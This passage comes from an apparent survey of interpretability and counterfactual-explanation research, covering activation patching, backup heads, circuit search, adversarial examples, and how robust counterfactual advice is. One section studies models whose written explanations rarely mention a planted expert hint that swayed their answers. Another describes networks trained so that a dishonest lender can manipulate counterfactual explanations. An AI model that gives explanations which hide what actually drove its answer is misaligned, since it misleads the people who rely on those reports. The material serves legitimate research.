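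Calling a component "enough" can also mislead, because an activation from a late layer carries the results of earlier ones. In another invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", even though computing its value required the head and both words. Researchers can trace such dependencies with path patching, which changes what one component passes to another but leaves its other connections unchanged.

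Noising and denoising also establish less than the definitions of necessary and sufficient reasons require. Replacing a necessary reason with anything else changes the decision, but noising tests only one replacement at a time. Denoising shows that an activation was enough for the prompts tested, but it may not be enough for others.

### Components that seem to take over

GPT-2 Small completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", using attention heads known as name movers. When researchers ablate, or switch off, a name mover, backup heads that normally contribute little produce the name instead. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers. It occurs even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have explained the redundancy.

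Backup components make the ablated one look less important than it was. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, *The Hydra Effect* found that the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2 to the correct answer's logit would lower the logit by only 0.6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked at individual heads across ordinary text and found that the compensation was imperfect and noisy.

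Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a component that seems to switch on as a backup when another part fails was active all along. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They changed the core's activation by a measured dose, λ, and recorded how much other components then contributed to the correct verdict.

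A dose of 1 leaves the core unchanged, a dose of −1 gives it the value it has for the opposite version of the statement, and a dose of 0 puts it halfway between the two. Suppose a core neuron's value is 5 for a true statement and 1 for the false version, so the halfway value is 3. Setting the neuron to zero during the true statement is a dose of −1.5, which makes its signal more "false" than the false statement would. Setting it to zero during the false statement is a dose of +1.5, which strengthens the signal the researcher wanted to remove.

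Between −1 and 1, Ahmad and colleagues found that a component's contribution approximately follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

The number "own" is what the component contributes at a dose of 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the unaltered model, the component contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which works against the correct verdict. With the core's signal removed, it contributes +1. The contribution rises because the core no longer suppresses the component, but a researcher who compared only these two runs might conclude that the component had taken over the core's role. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

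Of the 81 directions tested downstream of the core, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

This is good evidence against a single switch that trips at a fixed dose. But the lines are averages over many statements, and an average could also look like a line if a component switched on at different doses for different statements. The evidence comes from true-or-false verdicts and one older circuit, and for the verdicts the team had selected components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth. It seems too early to conclude that all compensation works this way.

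### Several circuits that pass the same test

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. Researchers often look for one by testing whether a small part of the network is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, but several parts can pass. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post in a series on choosing between circuits, demonstrates this in a toy network, treating each candidate subcircuit as one component and everything else as its environment. Several subcircuits got perfect scores for sufficiency, and several got perfect scores for necessity.

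Two tests involving the rest of the network distinguished the candidate subcircuits. A subcircuit is complete if the rest of the network can't recover the behaviour without it, so a backup elsewhere would make it fail this test. It is independent if the behaviour persists when the rest of the network is corrupted. Candidate 34 scored highest on both measures.

Even then, the result was not unique. Number 34 specified the subcircuit's components but not which connections between them counted. Different sets of connections got the same scores on all four tests, even when neither set contained the other. The problem also occurs outside toy networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) shows that changing the search settings, such as the type of intervention and the rule for discarding components, yields many different circuits in GPT-2 Small. It therefore takes more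 evidence to show that a circuit is *the* circuit behind a behaviour than to show that it can produce that behaviour.

### Activations that no prompt would produce

A patch can combine two normal activations into an abnormal one. Suppose the values of two neurons, measured from a central point, normally fall within a circle of radius 1. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). If a researcher copies the first neuron's value from the first prompt into the second, the pair becomes (1, 1). Each value is normal by itself, but the pair is about 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle.

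Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, proved that copying values this way will eventually produce activations outside the normal range, for almost any shape of that range. They then found that three popular methods all produced activations with a measurably different distribution from the natural one: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS.

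Some of these divergences are harmless. If the next layer uses only the sum of two activations, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 does not change what that layer computes. Conclusions about the layer as a whole are then safe, but conclusions about the individual activations may not be.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, or when it changes how the network would behave in other contexts. They illustrate a hidden pathway with a small invented network. Four activations feed three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network chooses class A if the units' outputs total more than zero. The patch adds the average difference between class A and class B to each class B case.

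| Case | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A, first | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary A, second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary B, first | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary B, second | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the patch | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the patch | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

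The patch flips both B cases to A, but through different units. The first case flips entirely through unit 3, which is inactive for every ordinary input, so this flip doesn't confirm that the patch turned on whatever makes an input an A. The second flips through unit 1, which ordinary A inputs also use. Grant and colleagues write that the patch crosses the boundary only through the abnormal pathway, but that isn't true of the second case.

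One suggested check is to move the patched activations to the nearest mixture of ordinary A activations and see whether the flip survives. In this example it doesn't, but the nearest mixture is the average of the two A cases, which the network doesn't classify as A. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how the flip came about.

Extending the example shows how a patch's effect can stay hidden until the context changes. With an extra context signal of 0.9, the patched network would choose a third class, C, but the unpatched one would not. Anyone who had tested the patch only at weaker signals would have thought it harmless. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend varying the context and reporting any units that become active only after the intervention.

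A related problem can arise when patching along a single direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes directions that combine two unrelated parts. One part distinguishes the two prompts but has no influence on the output. The other can influence the output but is normally dormant. Patching the combined direction changes the answer as expected, even though the network doesn't normally use that direction to represent the property being studied.

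Whether a divergence does harm depends on the conclusion someone draws from it. In slides on the paper, Grant and colleagues contrast finding "a" pathway that does something with finding "the" pathway. The flip through unit 3 shows that unit 3 is "a" pathway that can produce an A, but not that it is "the" pathway.

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for methods that learn which directions to patch, such as DAS. They add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to the training. Suppose a patch should produce an activation that means "red" and "square". The program averages the natural activations for red squares and penalises the patched one for differing from that average in length or direction. In a synthetic task, this reduced the gap between patched and natural activations from 0.043 to 0.024, while the share of patches with the predicted effect barely changed (98.1% against 97.7%).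 The learned directions also worked better on classes left out of training. The penalty reduced divergence in Alpaca too. But it reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell them apart.

### Editing a description of an activation

All these methods require a researcher to choose which numbers to change. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces natural-language autoencoders, which let a researcher describe the change in words. One language model writes a description of an activation, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original.

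Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually continued with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before it had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. Then they converted both versions into activations and subtracted the original from the edited one, which gave a direction Δ. Finally, they added this direction to the model's real activation, h, at the line break:

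h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the change relative to the activation h. When α is 0.5, the added part is half as long as h.

With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is good evidence that the activation influenced the rhyme, because damage alone might have prevented "rabbit" but would be unlikely to produce the words from the edited description. However, the intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

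The edit replaced several words throughout the description, so its success doesn't confirm each statement in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions can include false details, such as a king the text never mentioned, although the general theme is usually right. Karvonen and colleagues found that reading such descriptions didn't help predict the effects of prompt edits, so it makes sense to treat a description as a hypothesis and test it by intervention.

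### A standard of evidence for self-explanations

Guo and colleagues' copying experiment suggested that training can make a model's answer and explanation depend on shared computation. Whether an ordinary explanation draws on what caused the answer is a separate question, because the model might instead read its own answer and invent a plausible reason. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes a standard for claims about whether explanations draw on such causes, and tests the standard with a known cause.

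The cause was a sentence claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option in a multiple-choice question. It raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in the three main models. When the models explained their answers, two mentioned the expert in less than 2% of cases and the third in 6.4%. The computation behind an explanation could still use the sentence without the explanation mentioning it.

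Three kinds of internal evidence might seem to show such use. Eftekharizadeh compared each with a control that removed the information about which option the expert had named but otherwise changed as little as possible.

| Evidence | Apparent support | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry the effect | They carried 2.4 times as much as random ones in one set of questions | Random components of the same kind and layer, in a separate set | The ratio fell to 1.85, below the required 2 |
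| Activity copied from the answer shifts the explanation | A shift of 0.194 | Activity from a run in which the expert named another option | A shift of 0.189 |
| A direction predicts which option the expert named, and removing it shifts the explanation | Predictions were nearly perfect, and removal had a clear effect in Llama-3.2-3B | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels | It reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect |

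The most revealing control, which used scrambled labels, showed that most of the effect of the direction in Llama-3.2-3B came from the fitting procedure, not from information about the expert's choice. The direction had clearly outperformed random directions that matched the general pattern of the model's activations, a result many researchers would accept as sufficient. The standard requires that a control reproduce less than half of the effect, even after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

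Eftekharizadeh requires a causal claim to pass the control but doesn't treat passing as proof. A claim that fails is merely "not established". This caution is appropriate because the direction tests changed just one direction at one position. Even the largest effect was about 0.3% of what changing the sentence itself would have done, and nearly all the written explanations stayed exactly the same. The network could be using the expert's opinion through many directions that the tests didn't change.

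A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when the experiment replaced its activation along the direction with the value from the other version of the prompt. The effect was even smaller, about 0.05% of the effect of changing the sentence. The replacement also changed the activation about three times as much as the scrambled control did and about twelve times as much as the random one, so the larger effect could have come from the larger edit. Even if the edits were the same size, the explanation might depend on whether the expert agreed with the model's answer and not on which option the expert named, because the expert agreed in one version of the prompt and disagreed in the other.

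## When is a flipped input a reason and when is it an artefact?

A search for the smallest change that flips a decision can produce an unrealistic input, much as a patch inside a network can create activations that no prompt would produce. With images, the search often ends at an adversarial example, where faint specks flip the label. Security researchers look for such images on purpose, using almost the same formula. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example a counterfactual "by a different name".

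*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes two changes that would each have led a bank's program to approve a rejected applicant's loan. One is earning €5,000 more and having one loan fewer, which sounds like a reason for the rejection. The other is claiming to own two more pets than she does, which sounds like a trick.

### How similar the two searches are

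For a linear model, one can compare the two searches exactly. DeepFool, a well-known attack, changes an input x by

−f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

where f(x) is the model's score, w lists its weights, and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. The two-feature lender gave income a weight of 0.05 and savings a weight of 0.10, so ‖w‖² is 0.0125. For the applicant with a score of −1, DeepFool would raise income by 0.05/0.0125 = 4 and savings by 0.10/0.0125 = 8. That is £4,000 more income and £8,000 more savings, exactly what the search for the nearest approved applicant found with straight-line distance.

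Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, showed that Wachter's method and DeepFool agree in this way for linear scores if their settings match. For other settings, they derived an upper bound on the distance between the two answers, which shrinks as the original score approaches the target. (The setting they give for an exact match doesn't satisfy their own formula. The answers coincide when the penalty on distance is vanishingly small.)

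They also compared CCHVAE, which searches through a generator, with an attack that searches the same way. If both methods use the same generator and every feature may change, they minimise the same quantity. The bound is less informative here because it is the sum of the distances each search moved from the original, so it would hold even if the two answers lay in opposite directions.

Pawelczyk and colleagues used data on income and reoffending to measure how far attacks and explanation methods agreed on which features to change most. The average rank correlation between an attack and an explanation method was 0.90 to 1.00 when both searched directly or both used a generator. It fell as low as 0.63 when one method searched directly and the other used a generator. Agreement therefore depended more on how the methods searched than on whether their inventors had called them attacks or explanations.

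### Where the difference might lie

Wachter and colleagues thought adversarial attacks differ from good explanations in two ways. Attacks tend to change many values slightly, whereas a good explanation changes few. The altered images also don't come from the space of real images, so they aren't "possible worlds" in Lewis's sense. Browne and Swift (2020) reject both arguments in *Semantics and explanation*. Changing a single pixel is often enough to make a network mislabel an image, and naming that pixel explains nothing. Adversarial images have also fooled networks after researchers printed them and photographed the prints with cheap cameras, so they can occur in the world.

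Browne and Swift conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same and differ only in what their inputs mean to people. An applicant understands "income", but the redness of one pixel has no meaning by itself. They suggest that explanations of image labels could refer to neurons inside the network, if researchers could establish what those neurons represent. For example, a picture labelled "building" might have been labelled "car" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active.

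Freiesleben objects that attacks also exist for tables of meaningful features, as the pet example shows. He proposes that an adversarial example must get the wrong label, while a counterfactual may get a right or a wrong one. If a classifier of handwritten digits were never wrong, the smallest change that turned its "3" into a "9" would produce a picture of a 9. This classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing.

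A smaller difference, he adds, is that a counterfactual must be the closest input that flips the decision, while an attack only has to be close enough. If a counterfactual search returned a slightly more distant input that also changed the applicant's sex, sex would appear to be a cause of the refusal even if it had no effect.

*Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a 2024 textbook, treats a linear version of this idea by comparing the classifier's boundary with the true boundary between the categories. A small change produces an adversarial example if it moves the input across the classifier's boundary but not the true one. This can happen when the input is closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one, or when the two boundaries are at a large angle to each other.

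But some decisions have no true label to compare with. Browne and Swift point out that when a bank decides on a loan, there is no independent fact for its decision to match. Repayment could serve as the label, but the bank never finds out whether the people it refuses would have repaid.

Even when the new label is clearly wrong, the change that caused it may contain real information. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes earlier work in which researchers trained a classifier only on adversarial examples made with another classifier. This was possible because those pictures contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to distinguish the real categories. On this view, the patterns that flip a label are a real reason for the network's decision, though not one people can understand.

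Freiesleben's criterion seems the best definition of an attack, but it doesn't separate reasons from artefacts, because a change to the input can make the difference to a decision whether or not the new decision is right. A flip to the wrong label may be the most useful kind for a developer who wants to know what a network responds to.

### Why images are worse than loan forms

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose a linear classifier gives them weights with an average size of 0.001. Each value runs from 0 to 1, and the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record is 1/255. If we raise every value that has a positive weight by this amount and lower every value that has a negative weight, all the changes push the score in the same direction. The score rises by

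150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

Nobody would see the difference, but it would flip any image whose score was less than 0.59 below the boundary.

The calculation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). If a model has n inputs with an average weight of m, and each input may change by ε, the score can move by ε × m × n. With only two inputs, the score in the example could move by 0.000008. If each value in the full example went up or down at random, most of the changes would cancel out. With weights of equal size, the score would typically move by about 0.0015, almost 400 times less than if every change pushed it the same way.

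Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s and normally gets 1.6% of them wrong. When they changed every pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction, the classifier got 99% wrong. Each image has only 784 pixels, so the changes had to be much larger than 1/255, but people can still read the altered digits easily.

Deep networks are not linear, so the calculation explains them less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's output changes less linearly along the direction of an attack than along a random direction. Having many inputs is enough to make a linear classifier fragile, but the fragility of deep networks must have other causes too.

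In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric explanation. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, these images varied in over 130,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one kind of object vary in only about 20. If a class fills nearly all the dimensions, every image is close to it, so a tiny change to a photograph of a dog can make the network classify it as a cat without making it look any more like one.

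Part of that figure comes from starting with noise, which keeps most of its randomness when it needs only a slight adjustment. But this supports the explanation, because almost any noise is only a slight adjustment away from the class. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, had an equally large set of matching images for a caption made of random letters.

Across 18 networks tested on small images, classes had fewer dimensions in the networks that resisted attacks better. Even in the most resistant networks, they had about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for the real pictures. The adjusted noise started to look like a horse, a dog or a deer only in a few classes with especially few dimensions.

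### Keeping the changed image realistic

The most common remedy is a plausibility constraint, which for images usually means searching through a generator. Another method, ACE, begins with an adversarial search and uses a diffusion model to make the changes more meaningful, according to *FiRe* (2026). *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) describes how ACE passes the classifier's gradients through the steps that add and remove noise, which keeps the search from moving in adversarial directions.

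A generator doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a realistic picture of a cat can also get the label "dog". In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) compared five searches through a generator on animal photographs. They checked each result with a robust network, trained to keep its label when the input changes slightly. The semantic margin in the table is positive if, by that network's measure, the new picture lies among real pictures of the new class.

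| Search | How it measures the size of a change | Labels flipped | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | Pixel by pixel | 98% | −0.48 |
| VSGD | No measure | 92% | −0.14 |
| RSGD | Pixel by pixel, allowing for the generator's distortions | 96% | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C | Features of the classifier being explained | 94% | 0.05 |
| PCG | Features of a robust network | 95% | 0.74 |

The search that flipped the most labels had the worst margin, so ranking these methods by validity alone would have been misleading. PCG, the method Zaher and colleagues propose, starts from a real picture of the target class instead of the original. It finds a path between the two along which the robust network's features change as gradually as possible, then pulls the end of the path back towards the original while keeping the new label. The semantic margin somewhat favours PCG because both rely on robust features.

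PCG skips flips that the classifier itself treats as closer to the original. It uses the robust network to determine which changes count as small, so the explanation partly reflects how that network represents images. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the explained classifier to find the important region of the image and concentrating the attack there. The method still needs a diffusion model to make the result realistic.

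### When realism hides the reason

Suppose a classifier labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" only when there is a small printed mark in one corner, because the hospital with the sickest patients prints one on its images. A generator trained on the same X-rays has learned that the mark and cloudy lungs occur together, so a search through the generator adds both to flip a "healthy" label. A doctor sees the cloudy lungs and concludes that the classifier has learned a proper sign of disease. A search that changes pixels directly would alter only the corner, which would look like a meaningless smudge but would show what the classifier uses.

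The smudge reveals a defect in the classifier, while the cloudy lungs come from the explanation tool. It can be hard to tell which kind of problem a picture shows. Kelly and colleagues warn that a generated counterfactual may reflect the classifier's boundary, the generator's assumptions about images, or accidents of the search, and that a very realistic picture can obscure the evidence the classifier used. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) similarly criticises diffusion methods designed for realism because their explanations often don't match the model's decision logic.

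An unrealistic flip can also have practical consequences. Freiesleben imagines a postal service that uses a classifier to read handwritten digits and pays the sender €5 for each misdelivered letter. If random dots around a 0 make the classifier read it as a 5, a fraudster could print those dots on envelopes. The postal service would want to know about such dots even though hardly any honest customer would draw them.

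Some researchers have tried to define when a changed image is faithful to the classifier. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) gives three conditions:

- the image is realistic,
- similar realistic images also get the new label, and
- the change runs at right angles to the classifier's decision boundary.

DeepFool's change to the loan application is perpendicular to the boundary, so an attack can fully meet the last condition. The other two conditions therefore have to exclude attacks, but nobody can check them directly for large images. Instead, the paper retrains a second classifier and reports the share of flips that also change that classifier's decision, called the non-adversarial rate.

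This test can go wrong in both directions. Goodfellow and colleagues note that different networks often mislabel the same adversarial example, so a flip may pass the test and still be adversarial. A flip may also fail the test because it depends on a peculiarity of the first classifier, even though an explanation of that classifier should include the peculiarity.

### Changing the model instead of the explanation

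*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) introduces ECCCo, a method that prioritises faithfulness to the model. It looks for changed inputs that fit what the model has learned about the target class, without using a separate generator to define what is realistic. These counterfactuals are therefore plausible only if what the model has learned is plausible.

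Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, try to improve the model so that its faithful counterfactuals also become plausible. During training, the program repeatedly searches for changes that would flip the model's current decisions and uses the results to adjust the model's weights, θ. It minimises

min over θ: yloss(M(x), y) + λ₁ · div + λ₂ · advloss + λ₃ · ridge

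The first term is the ordinary penalty for giving a training example x the wrong label. The second compares a finished counterfactual, x′, with a real example of the target class, x⁺:

div = M(x′)[y⁺] − M(x⁺)[y⁺]

M(·)[y⁺] is the model's raw score for the target class y⁺. Training reduces div by lowering the counterfactual's score and raising the real example's. Suppose a lender's model would approve an invented applicant who looks nothing like anyone who has repaid a loan. Training lowers that applicant's score, so later searches must find other counterfactuals. As the counterfactuals become more like real cases, the lowering and raising of scores balance out.

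The third term uses inputs that the same search passes through before it reaches a flip. These barely differ from the original, and training teaches the model to keep the original label for them. This is a form of adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by including attacks among its training examples. In one earlier test by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut a network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The last term keeps the raw scores from growing too large.

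Altmeyer and colleagues compared small networks trained with and without the method on nine datasets, four of them artificial, and used ECCCo to find the counterfactuals. The table shows some of the results. "Cost" is how far a person's features have to move to flip the decision when certain features, such as age, can't change. The validity figures are for searches in which all features could change.

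| Data | Distance from real cases of the target class | Cost with protected features | Validity without and with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (artificial) | −59% | −43% | 51%, 100% |
| Census income | no clear change | no clear change | 99%, 68% |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 100%, 100% |
| Credit card default | −10% | +18% | 100%, 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100%, 94% |
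| Handwritten digits | −6% | +35% | 100%, 100% |
| Average of all nine | −16% | −18% | 94%, 91% |

The paper's headline figure is a reduction in implausibility of up to 90%, but this figure comes from the artificial circles and a second measure, which compares whole groups of cases. On the real tabular data, the average distance fell by about a tenth or not at all. The networks became much more robust to attacks, and their accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed except on Give Me Some Credit, a set of loan records.

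Average validity fell only slightly, but it fell much more on some datasets. On the census data, about a third of searches failed, compared with 1% before. Altmeyer and colleagues expect some of this, because the method removes flips that need only small changes but are implausible, and they note that longer searches would succeed more often. The same removal probably explains why flipping the digits now took larger changes, since small ones could easily make the ordinary network misclassify an image.

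To protect a feature such as age, the training ignores implausibility in that feature, which pushes the model to rely on other features. On the credit card data, the network's measured sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero. On the Give Me Some Credit data, it rose from 0.16 to 0.71, even though smaller changes were now enough to flip a decision. Altmeyer and colleagues also warn that other features can stand in for a protected one, and that a model's owner could use the method to steer explanations towards features that disadvantaged groups find harder to change.

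Counterfactual training produces a new model with a different decision boundary, so it doesn't explain the original one. The method also works when applied only during the second half of training, so a company might use it to fine-tune an existing model, but that changes the model too. If a lender refused someone, retrained its model this way and then took an explanation from the new version, the explanation could be plausible but wrong about why the person was refused.

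This objection does not apply to future decisions as long as the same model is used to make and explain them. Retraining the model to remove implausible flips is also better than hiding them with a generator, because it makes the model harder to fool. But those flips are evidence of how the old model worked, so anyone investigating its past decisions needs a copy from before the retraining.

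## How far can one flip be trusted as a guide to a complex model?

A flip shows how a model treats two inputs, the original and the changed one. People who receive a counterfactual explanation usually assume more than that. An applicant who learns that another £10,000 in savings would have got her the loan assumes that £11,000 would also have been enough, that £10,000 will still be enough by the time she has saved it, and that someone very like her would have received similar advice. Researchers have tested such assumptions since about 2020, mostly on tables of personal data, and several theorems now show when they can fail.

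### Similar people, different advice

Gradient searches such as Wachter's usually start from the applicant's own data and can stop at a local minimum, so two nearly identical applicants may get very different answers. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed how large the difference can become by training networks to exploit this weakness. When the data of someone in a favoured group was altered slightly before the search, the search found a much smaller change that would reverse the decision. In one illustration with German credit data, the alteration was half a year in a man's age. An auditor who ran the search on the unaltered data would usually have found that the favoured group and other applicants needed changes of similar size.

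The table shows the average size of the recommended change for the favoured group. The crime data describe US communities, and the network predicts whether they have violent crime.

| Search method | Crime data, usual cost | Crime data, cost after the small change | Times cheaper, crime data | Times cheaper, credit data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 35.3 | 1.8 | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| Wachter, favouring fewer changes | 52.1 | 22.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
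| Guided by typical cases | 22.7 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| DiCE | 42.6 | 9.6 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

The manipulated networks were at most about three percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, so checking their accuracy would not have exposed the manipulation. Slack and colleagues think the crime data were easier to exploit because the search could change 99 features there and only 7 in the credit data. Removing features from the search made the manipulation less effective. Starting the search from a randomly shifted point also reduced the advantage, to a factor of 1.2 with Wachter's method on the crime data. The manipulated network in that test was only 75% accurate, compared with 81% for an ordinary network.

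The table measures the size of each change as its distance from the original data. The nearer flip would therefore have worked even without the slight alteration to the data, but the usual search missed it. An exact search can't go wrong in this way. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, the distances to their nearest flips differ by at most 0.1, because one applicant could always move to the other's position and continue from there. The experiment is evidence against searches that don't guarantee finding the nearest flip. It shows what a dishonest lender could do, but not how often ordinary models behave like this.

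Counterfactuals can also differ when no one manipulates the search. Stefanowski reports that even very similar methods produce counterfactuals with significantly different feature values, so the advice an applicant gets can depend on which software the lender uses.

Even an exact search can give opposite advice to two nearly identical applicants. Suppose a model with two features refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 1 and approves everyone else. For an applicant 0.01 to the right of the centre, the nearest approved point is on the right edge of the circle, and for one 0.01 to the left, it is on the left edge.

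*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) uses this example and proves a general result. It calls a method recourse sensitive if its explanation points towards a good enough outcome whenever the person can reach one within a given distance, and robust if the explanation changes gradually as the input changes. Under mild conditions, whatever the distance and the threshold for a good enough outcome, there is a continuous model for which no method that gives one explanation per input can have both properties. The theorem covers feature weights as well as counterfactuals.

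One feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose a model refuses everyone whose value is between −1 and 1, and people can change their value by at most 1.5. Someone at −0.8 can succeed only by moving down, and someone at 0.8 only by moving up. Between −0.5 and 0.5, either direction works. If the advice changes gradually from "down" to "up", it must be "stay where you are" at some point in the middle. That advice is wrong, because everyone there could succeed by moving.

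The same conflict arises whenever some people can succeed only by changing in one direction, others only by changing in the opposite direction, and those between them by changing in either. Fokkema and colleagues expect this to happen in most models used in practice, including decision trees and neural networks. Hardly anyone is exactly at the point where the advice switches, but everyone close to it has a near neighbour who would receive very different advice.

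The conflict disappears if the approved region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each person then has a single nearest approved point, which moves gradually as their details change. Linear models satisfy this condition, but few complex ones do. Another solution is to offer several options at once. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that returns a varied set of counterfactuals. Under some assumptions, two similar people are guaranteed to get sets that contain similar options.

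If a lender can give only one answer, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness. That seems right, because an applicant can use advice that differs from her neighbour's as long as it works.

### Retrained and rival models

The smallest change that flips a decision only just reaches the decision boundary, so even a slight shift in the boundary can undo it. The lender's two-feature model computed a score of 0.05 × income + 0.10 × savings − 4, and £10,000 more in savings would have moved the refused applicant from −1 to the boundary at zero. If the lender retrains the model while she saves the money, and the weight on savings falls from 0.10 to 0.09, her new score is −0.15 and the lender refuses her again. Under the new model, she would have needed to save about £11,700.

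Retraining can move the boundary even if the data stay almost the same. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021) describes a test in which researchers trained a network, found counterfactuals for it, and then trained 200 more. For 100 they left out a single training case, and for the other 100 they changed only the random numbers that training starts from. They then measured how many of the counterfactuals had stopped working.

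Two models can also be equally accurate and still disagree about individuals, which researchers call model multiplicity or predictive multiplicity. In an example from *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025), one of two equally accurate models would require an applicant to earn £5,000 more, and the other £15,000 more. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020) examined whether advice computed for one model also works for other equally accurate models. According to Jiang and colleagues, it often did not. Plausible counterfactuals worked for the other models more often than the closest ones did, but still far from always, and they required larger changes.

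One response is to look for a change that satisfies all the candidate models. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, looks for the changed input x that solves

min over x, max over h in H: ℓ(h(x), 1), subject to c(x₀, x) ≤ δ

H is the set of competing models, and h(x) is the probability of approval according to model h. The loss ℓ falls as that probability rises, so the maximum loss comes from the model that gives the lowest probability of approval. The cost c of moving from the original input x₀ must stay within the person's budget δ.

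Suppose the lender has a second model that is equally accurate, with the score 0.08 × income + 0.02 × savings − 5. The applicant earns £50,000 and has saved £5,000, so this model refuses her too.

| Which model must approve | More income | More savings | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | £4,000 | £8,000 | 8.9 |
| Second | £10,600 | £2,600 | 10.9 |
| Both | £10,000 | £5,000 | 11.2 |

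The best change for either model fails under the other. If the applicant can move a distance of at most 11, she could satisfy either model alone but not both. With more complicated models, the approved regions may not overlap at all, and then no change of any size would satisfy both.

Jabbari's algorithm works like a game between two players. In each round, one player finds the best change for a weighted mixture of the models, and the other raises the weights of the models on which that change works least well. Tests on one artificial and five real datasets included linear models, neural networks, decision trees and mixtures of model types. The algorithm often found changes that worked for all the models. Larger budgets generally helped, but success could be much rarer when the change had to work for more diverse models.

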